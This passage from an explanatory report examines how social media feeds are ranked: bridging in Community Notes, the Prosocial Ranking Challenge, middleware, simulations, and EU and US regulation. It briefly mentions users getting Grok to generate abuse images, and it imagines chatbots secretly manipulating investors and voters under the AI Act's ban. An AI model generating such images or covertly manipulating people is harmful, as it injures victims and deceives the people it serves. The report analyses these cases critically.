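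Suppose that 80 raters are at +1 on the scale and 20 are at −1, and that everyone's baseline is 0.3. One note averages 0.9 from the larger group and 0.1 from the smaller, while another averages 0.72 from both. A simple average favours the one-sided note, by 0.74 to 0.72. The formula gives a different result:

One-sided note: 0.9 = 0.3 + i_n + f_n and 0.1 = 0.3 + i_n − f_n, so i_n = 0.2

Balanced note: 0.72 = 0.3 + i_n + f_n and 0.72 = 0.3 + i_n − f_n, so i_n = 0.42

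Only the balanced note passes 0.40, and in practice it would first need enough ratings. X's formula pulls a note's score towards zero when it has few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this is like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. With 100 real ratings, the balanced note would score 0.42 × 100/109, or about 0.385. It would need about 180 to reach 0.40 and be published.

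### Few notes, and late ones

This caution stops a handful of friends from getting a note published on X just by liking it, but it also keeps many good notes hidden. X publishes about 9 per cent of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, and Meta publishes 6 per cent with a similar system. Studies that Laprevotte cites found that notes reduce resharing by 45 to 62 per cent, but that they usually appear after about 80 per cent of a post's engagement has happened. By a rough calculation, a typical published note therefore prevents only about a tenth of a post's resharing.

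Faster rating would remove only part of the delay. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that it took a median of 10.4 hours for anyone to write a note on a misleading health post, and that rating took another 7.2 hours. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, in several respects, as those of notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 real notes, this rule published 35,945 that X hadn't. But for notes that X had also published, it was typically less than an hour faster.

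The shortage of ratings is also getting worse. X has let AI systems write notes since July 2025. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that note submissions rose by 59 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35 per cent. These figures imply that total ratings hardly grew.

Bridging can also fail when people manipulate it or when a community has more than one division. Simulations that Laprevotte cites suggest that 5 to 20 per cent of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes. X places everyone on a single scale, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). In a country divided by both religion and class, a note might therefore pass by pleasing both religious groups even if most poor people objected.

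X used simple majority rule for Community Notes until 28 February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares the months before and after the switch to bridging, and concludes that the change made moderation less polarised. But Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine four days earlier, so the subjects people argued about changed at almost the same time. Community Notes also doesn't decide the order of posts in a feed, so its example shows that a large platform can run a bridging system but not that bridging makes a feed's readers less hostile.

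### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues tested bridging and related ideas on people's own feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, from which a panel of academics helped choose three, and added two of their own. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives:

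- Constructive language: moved up posts and comments that Google's classifiers rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Constructive and less toxic: did the same, but also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- Challenging stereotypes: replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
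- Diverse approval: replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- Added news: inserted posts from 95 reliable and politically varied news outlets, up to 15 per cent of the feed.

The table shows how each group changed compared with the control group. The first two columns are in standard deviations and the others in minutes per day. A dagger marks results with p below 0.05.

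| Ranker | Affective polarisation | Quality of experience | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive language | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Constructive and less toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | −0.22† | +0.48† |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | −0.14 | +0.36† |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51† |
| Added news | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | −0.04 | +0.19 |
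| All five (as reported) | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | −0.20† | +0.32† |

Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 SD overall, measured with an index that combined feeling thermometers with questions about having friends in each party. The thermometer gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40, but this result was not significant on its own (p was between 0.05 and 0.1). People seemed to become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by about equal amounts. Committed party members might not consider cooling towards their own party an improvement.

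The evidence that people's experiences got worse is stronger than the evidence that polarisation fell. The researchers asked whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen content that was bad for the world. The decline in experience would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the ten outcomes tested, but the fall in polarisation would not. Well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence and beliefs about whether opponents supported it did not detectably change. Neither did news knowledge, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

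Reported daily use fell by about 7 per cent on Facebook and 11 per cent on Reddit, and rose by about 11 per cent on X. But these changes are almost identical to the combined results for the two constructive-language rankers. A simple average of all five rankers would be about −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. The other three rankers started about a month later, and the statistical model may have given them little weight. We therefore can't assume that the gain on X is typical of all five, especially since the diverse-approval ranker reduced time there by a sixth.

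The constructive and less toxic ranker looks like the best compromise for a platform. It had nearly the largest effect on polarisation, did not detectably worsen people's experiences and increased time on X by 16 per cent, although Facebook and Reddit would lose some use. But the trial was too small to establish that this ranker was better than the others.

Diverse approval is the closest of the five to the two-post example, and it had the smallest effect on polarisation. Cross-party approval may be a weak remedy, or the ranker may have judged it poorly, since it relied on a language model's guesses about what Republicans and Democrats would value and Stray and colleagues did not systematically check those guesses. The trial gives better support for demoting outrage and adding news than for bridging in its original sense.

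### How much is 1.5 degrees?

Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-degree narrowing of the thermometer gap with the gap's average growth in the United States of 0.6 degrees a year, so the narrowing would undo about two and a half years of growth. The fall of 0.027 standard deviations (SD) in the index would undo only about 1.6 years, because participants' thermometer gaps had an SD of about 35 degrees, which makes a year's growth about 0.017 SD. Most of the gap remains, since 1.5 degrees is less than 4 per cent of it.

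Other attempts to reduce partisan hostility have lowered it by an average of 5.4 degrees, according to a review that Stray and colleagues cite. But most of these were single sessions whose effects may fade, while a platform could change its ranking for everyone and keep the change in place. The researchers also argue that the effect would be larger if a platform made the change itself, though some of their reasons are stronger than others.

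The most convincing reason is that the extension worked only on computers. Participants had to do at least 30 per cent of their social media use on a computer. If a typical participant did half of it that way, and the effect is proportional to exposure, changing the phone app as well would double the effect to about 3 degrees.

People might also influence each other. If each person picked up half of the average change among their contacts, the effect would double again, to about 6 degrees, or a seventh of the gap. The researchers cite evidence that less polarised people share less polarising content, but nobody has measured how much of this change people pass on, and it could be close to zero.

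Creators' responses are the hardest to predict. They might write more constructive posts if a platform rewarded such posts, just as European parties said they became more negative after Facebook's 2018 ranking change. They might also learn to phrase attacks as concern. A post such as "I worry about what those people teach their children" could score well for compassion and still insult the people it describes. In the mathematical model in *Spiral of Silence*, people post only if they expect the reactions to make it worthwhile, and even neutral moderation can polarise what they create.

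There are also reasons to expect less from a full launch. Fewer than 4 per cent of the people who began the screening survey ended up in the trial, and participants who disliked the extension could uninstall it. If a whole platform changed its ranking, users who disliked the change might move to a rival. The researchers think people adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so running it for years wouldn't necessarily increase the effect much. A larger effect is plausible, but we can't tell from the trial how much larger it would be.

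### Letting people choose

Ranking posts by each person's stated values means a platform doesn't have to decide what is good for everyone. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) gave people up to 19 sliders for values such as caring, tradition and pleasure. A language model estimated how strongly each post expressed each value. The system then multiplied each estimate by its slider setting and ranked posts by the total. The resulting order was almost unrelated to X's (average correlation 0.06).

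People who had moved one slider correctly told their own feed from X's unlabelled one 73 per cent of the time, and those who had moved several did so 62 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Each person took part in a single session, so we can't tell from these experiments whether anyone would keep using such a feed. The experiments didn't measure hostility either, and the sliders would let a user turn up dominance and turn down tolerance. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, the feed became less angry and hostile, but it also showed fewer tweets from readers' political opponents.

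People could instead subscribe to rankers made by third parties, which researchers call middleware. A civil rights group or a newspaper could then offer its own feed, and no single owner would control what everyone saw. Bluesky has allowed this since 2023. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, analysed 88,302 of its custom feeds, using likes to estimate subscriber numbers. By that estimate, nearly 40,000 feeds had no subscribers. The rest had a median of three, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000.

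Most of these feeds typically collect posts that contain certain keywords, for hobbies such as gardening or board games, rather than competing with a platform's main ranking. Zhou and colleagues also interviewed 24 creators, mostly unpaid volunteers, who lacked detailed data on how people used their feeds. Middleware therefore uses few of a platform's resources but relies heavily on volunteers. There is no evidence yet that it reduces hostility.

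Chronological feeds are the simplest option, but they did not detectably change affective polarisation in the trials on Facebook, Instagram and X. They also cut the time people spent on Facebook by a fifth, a much larger drop than any ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge caused.

### Fixes that fail in simulations

Simulations let researchers change the feed for a whole community, which the field trials could not do. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) used language models to simulate 500 Americans with different backgrounds and politics. Over 10,000 steps, they posted about the news, reposted and followed each other. Half of the posts in each user's feed came from accounts they followed, and half were popular posts from other accounts. The users sorted themselves into partisan groups. A tenth of the users attracted more than three-quarters of all followers, and more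 partisan users were slightly more popular.

The researchers then tried six changes, in forms more extreme than a company would probably accept:

- A chronological feed spread attention much more evenly. The most popular user had 56 followers on average, compared with 203 before. But it strengthened the link between being extreme and being popular, perhaps because extreme posts stood out more.
- Bridging, which used Google's classifiers for constructive language, weakened that link and slightly increased the number of follows across party lines. It also concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts.
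- Showing people more posts from the other party had little effect, because they kept engaging with their own side.
- Demoting popular posts spread attention somewhat but did not reduce partisan sorting.
- Hiding follower counts or users' biographies changed little.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come less from algorithms than from the way reposts build follower networks. Their basic platform filled half of every feed with popular posts, which is a simple form of engagement ranking, although they describe it as having no recommendation algorithm. The chronological feed result supports their argument better, because partisan sorting continued without that ranking.

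By contrast, another simulation with language models as users produced more polarisation with recommendations than without them, whether the system recommended new contacts or individual posts (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and Shirzadi, 2026, *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*).

Such simulations may predict clicks better than attitudes. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), 13,835 simulated users engaged more with news when the feed contained more of it or ranked it higher, and the results for adding news broadly matched those of a study with real people. But people can engage with news without learning from it or disliking their opponents less. Larooij and Törnberg didn't measure hostility, so their results point to possible side effects but don't show that bridging can't make people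 less hostile. The penalties other researchers have proposed for changing people's opinions have also been tested only in models and simulations.

### Who decides what is prosocial?

A ranker that reduces polarisation also steers people, because it aims to change how they feel about politics. Every ranking influences people somehow, but that doesn't settle who should choose the direction of that influence. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. Still, they and other academics chose the rankers and the measures of success. Google's Jigsaw unit helped fund the two constructive-language rankers, and outside rating companies helped determine which news outlets counted as reliable.

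Smaller design choices can matter as much. For the ranker that challenged stereotypes, a language model screened the posts the system might add and rejected those it classified as too partisan, outraged or pessimistic. Participants had agreed to take part and could leave, and the screening did not apply to the rest of their feeds, but a government could apply the same kind of classifier to every post.

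China's internet regulator already polices similar qualities. In September 2025 it announced a two-month campaign against "inciting extreme group antagonism", fear, hostility and excessive pessimism, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's War on Negative Energy*. Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments* reported that the official aim was a more civil and rational internet, and that inspectors were to check recommendations and trending topics as well as comments. The campaign's targets included posts claiming that "hard work is useless", according to The Independent.

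Some of those targets, such as publishing people's private details to intimidate them, are real abuses. But the campaign also targeted people who complained about society. Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025) describes how creators who promoted "lying flat", or refusing to compete for success, disappeared from Chinese platforms. Meanwhile, the platforms promoted stories that encouraged young people to stay optimistic in low-paid jobs.

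Bridging could suppress dissent even if no posts are removed. Suppose that 80 of 100 opposition supporters like an accurate report of police violence, but only 5 of 100 government supporters do. The report's bridging score is 5, the same as that of the post mocking right-wing voters. A group that won't listen to a complaint can in effect veto it. *Community by Design* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, which is to let a divisive post rank highly if the system can balance it with similar posts from other groups. People might then see the report, though perhaps next to a denial from the police.

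Researchers can compare five rankers and keep the one that most reduces hostility between parties. A government could just as easily use the same method to find the ranker that most increases trust in the president. To make this harder, a platform could publish its classifiers and weights, let outsiders check which posts lose reach, and give minorities a say in the ranking's goals. It could also let people turn the ranker off, but a dissident could still lose reach among people who left it on.

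## What does the law require of those who run these systems?

The European Union requires the largest platforms to look for and reduce harms that their algorithms may cause, including harm to public debate. The United States has no comparable federal law, and its courts protect much of what platforms do with their feeds. Even in Europe, regulators have mostly focused on harm to individuals, such as damage to mental health, and do not appear to have ruled against any platform for setting groups against each other.

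### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The main European law is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT and gave them four months to comply, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The duties will therefore soon cover a chatbot as well as feeds. ChatGPT had declared 159.1 million EU users, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

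At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design or use of their services. The DSA lists four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections or public security
- harm to public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence

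Companies must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, which can include changing a recommender. A feed that turns two communities against each other could fall under the third kind of risk even if every post in it is legal. But the DSA doesn't define civic discourse, so it is unclear how much hostility would count as harm.

The companies must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which is the use of personal data to predict, for example, a person's interests. A chronological feed of followed accounts would normally qualify. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this option easier to find and to stop its apps from switching people back to the profiled feed. The option gives people more control, but it probably won't reduce affective polarisation much, since chronological feeds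 didn't detectably reduce it in the field trials.

Platforms must also share internal data, on request, with researchers approved by a national regulator to study systemic risks. These researchers could ask for the viewing records that studies of violence have lacked, which could help to fill the largest gap in the evidence. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. Researchers can request data only to study risks within the EU, so the rule is little help to anyone studying Myanmar or Ethiopia.

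A company that breaks these rules can face a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, plus daily penalties if it doesn't stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU and that a calmer feed there would cut that revenue by 8 per cent. It would lose 2 per cent of its total revenue each year, so the maximum fine would equal three years of that lost revenue. The platform has a strong incentive to comply if it expects the maximum fine, but a weak one if it expects a small fine after a long investigation.

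### Enforcement so far

The Commission issued its first DSA fine on 5 December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million for breaking transparency rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026). One breach was obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine did not concern how X ranks posts. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct its violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

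The European Commission challenged TikTok's ranking itself on 6 November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. It objected to the feed's "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. The Commission argued that when a user repeatedly watches such videos, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act*, 2026). X's ranker also seems to have mistakenly counted angry replies as signs of interest.

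EU officials wanted to test the effect of repetition, so they studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, and said they had not needed the exact algorithm (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). They found that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while, because the system gave more weight to viewing time than to what users said they wanted.

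TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives people "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. It can now examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

TikTok's own risk report does little to help its case. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the company uses "dispersion" models to break up runs of similar videos, even when each video is allowed under its rules. But TikTok's evidence that the remaining risk was only medium included the number of videos it had removed for breaking those rules. That number doesn't show whether someone still sees five permitted videos about losing weight in a row.

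The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on people's explicit preferences and to stop using viewing time to choose videos. That might help someone who keeps watching sad videos but doesn't want to see them. It might do less to reduce hostility between groups, because the people in Milli and colleagues' audit mainly objected to attacks on their own side.

The table shows the main cases that bear on the design of these services, with their position in early December 2026.

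| Case | Stage | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's addictive design | Preliminary findings, February 2026 | Physical and mental health |
| Facebook's and Instagram's addictive design | Findings, July 2026 | Compulsive use |
| TikTok's "For You" feed | Preliminary findings, November 2026 | Mental health |
| Grok's features on X | Under investigation since January 2026 | Illegal sexual images and their victims |
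| X's recommender | Under investigation since December 2023 | All systemic risks, including civic discourse |

The July findings against Meta covered infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). The complaint was that these features are addictive, although personalised recommendations can also affect groups. A further preliminary finding against Meta, on 3 December, was about scam adverts.

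Only the X recommender case in this table could easily extend to group conflict. The European Commission widened that case in January 2026 (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It now covers every systemic risk the recommender might pose, including the effects of switching to a system based on Grok, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* describes the new system as replacing complex rules on toxicity with feedback based on users' reports. Such a system could miss hostility that people reply to instead of reporting. The Commission does not appear to have announced a decision on the recommender after almost three years. The French criminal investigation of X is separate.

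In December 2024 the Commission also began investigating whether TikTok had protected Romania's presidential election from manipulation, including manipulation of the app's recommender. None of the three sets of findings against TikTok in 2026 came from that case. A finding about election interference wouldn't necessarily address hostility between communities, because a campaign can distort a vote without making people dislike each other.

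### Companies assessing themselves

The DSA depends heavily on companies' willingness to report their own faults. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its platform. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse images as a low risk. In late 2025 and early 2026, users got Grok to make at least 23,000 such images. A company that can overlook such an obvious risk is unlikely to report that its feed makes neighbours distrust each other.

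Campaigners have found similar weaknesses in how companies assess risks to democracy. Reich and Calabrese (2025), in *Beyond Disinformation*, argue that the first reports ignored the real threats. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* assesses the next round partly by whether companies attribute a risk to their service's structure or to other people's misuse of it. TikTok does the latter in its report when it writes that risks to adults may arise from "the way some Adult Users use the Platform".

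### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. Since February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. By design or in effect, it materially distorts the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
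3. It thereby causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company can't escape it by saying it meant no harm. A chatbot secretly instructed to talk vulnerable people into ruinous investments would clearly violate it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

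The Act's wording fits an engagement-ranked feed much less well. The feed shows people real posts by real authors, and a ranker that promotes insults because they draw replies may not be using a "purposefully manipulative" technique. The feed may also change someone's feelings over several years without leading to any particular decision. The Act's preamble recognises that harm can accumulate over time, but it explains significant harm mainly in terms of health and money, rather than harms such as a gradual loss of trust between two communities.

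The ban is also hard to apply to small effects on many people. If a secretly slanted chatbot talked to 10 million voters and changed the vote of one in 200, it would change 50,000 votes, which could decide a close election. But any one voter would have a 99.5 per cent chance of having voted the same way without it, so hardly anyone could show that it had changed their vote. The ban does mention groups, and a regulator might try to prove the effect with a randomised trial, but the Act leaves open whether such a small statistical shift would count as a material distortion.

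In 2026 the EU extended the Act's bans to AI tools that undress people in photographs. Victims of those tools can identify what harmed them and what the harm was, but members of a slowly polarising community can't.

### The United States

American law makes it hard to sue a platform over what its users post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of other people's content, and many courts have applied this protection to the platform's recommendations of that content too.

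One such case followed the 2015 murder of nine Black worshippers by a white supremacist at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. The daughter of one victim sued Meta, arguing that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred her claims, because choosing and arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them. In the Kenyan case over Ethiopia, however, a court has ruled that it can hear the claims.

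Another appeals court disagreed in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok's "For You" feed showed her a video of a choking challenge. The court reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but decided the case without doing so.

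If a feed is the company's own speech, however, the First Amendment may protect it from regulation. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts, but said that a platform is expressing itself when it curates a feed according to its own standards. The Court left open whether the same protection applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

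That distinction could, oddly, make accidental harm easier to regulate under American law than deliberate steering. An owner who openly promotes one party's posts is expressing a view, and so may have stronger protection than a company whose algorithm promotes insults only because they get replies.

States have had more success with laws about children. In 2024 California and New York passed laws that restrict personalised "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of California's law, though companies can still challenge how the state applies it. TikTok also reached a settlement in Alabama, but European officials told Martin and other journalists that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case. Like most of the European cases, these measures focus on individual users' well-being,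 and they do not cover adults' political feeds.

### What can a court or regulator prove?

Harm to an identifiable person is easier to prove than a change in a community's beliefs. A doctor can examine a teenager with an eating disorder, and investigators can see which videos the teenager watched. The investigators still have to show that the videos contributed to the disorder, but they know whose health is at issue and what recovery would look like. Communities have no equivalent of a medical record, and their members may disagree about whether the community has been harmed.

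Companies' own experiments can provide better evidence than either. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok had excluded about 10 per cent of its users from changes meant to limit repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of those users was a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing the whole group with other users could show whether the changes protected people, although the sequence of events in one case can't prove what caused that death. The comparison would be less useful for studying hostility, because hostility can spread between the two groups.

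The DSA covers foreseeable risks, so the Commission could act against a platform that had failed to investigate whether its feed increased hostility, without first proving that the feed had done so. The Commission could ask for trials that randomise whole communities, and bad results would give it a reason to order changes. This would be a much more modest use of the law than punishing X or TikTok for polarising a country, and the evidence would support it better.

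Even so, regulators need oversight. Florida and Texas tried to override platforms' judgement about political posts, and China's campaign against "negative" sentiment suppressed complaints about society. Courts can review the Commission's decisions under the DSA, but the law leaves terms such as "civic discourse" undefined, which gives the Commission wide discretion. In a crisis, the Commission can require platforms to take special measures for up to three months, with one extension. Officials keep their methods for testing TikTok secret so that platforms can't game them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check the officials' work.

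According to Vergnolle, the American administration has already put intense pressure on European regulators to enforce the DSA less strictly. A duty to test a feed and publish the results is harder to abuse than a power to decide which opinions the feed promotes, because opponents of the government can examine the same results. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, is similarly limited. It would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement when they recommend content to children, but it would not tell platforms which views to show.
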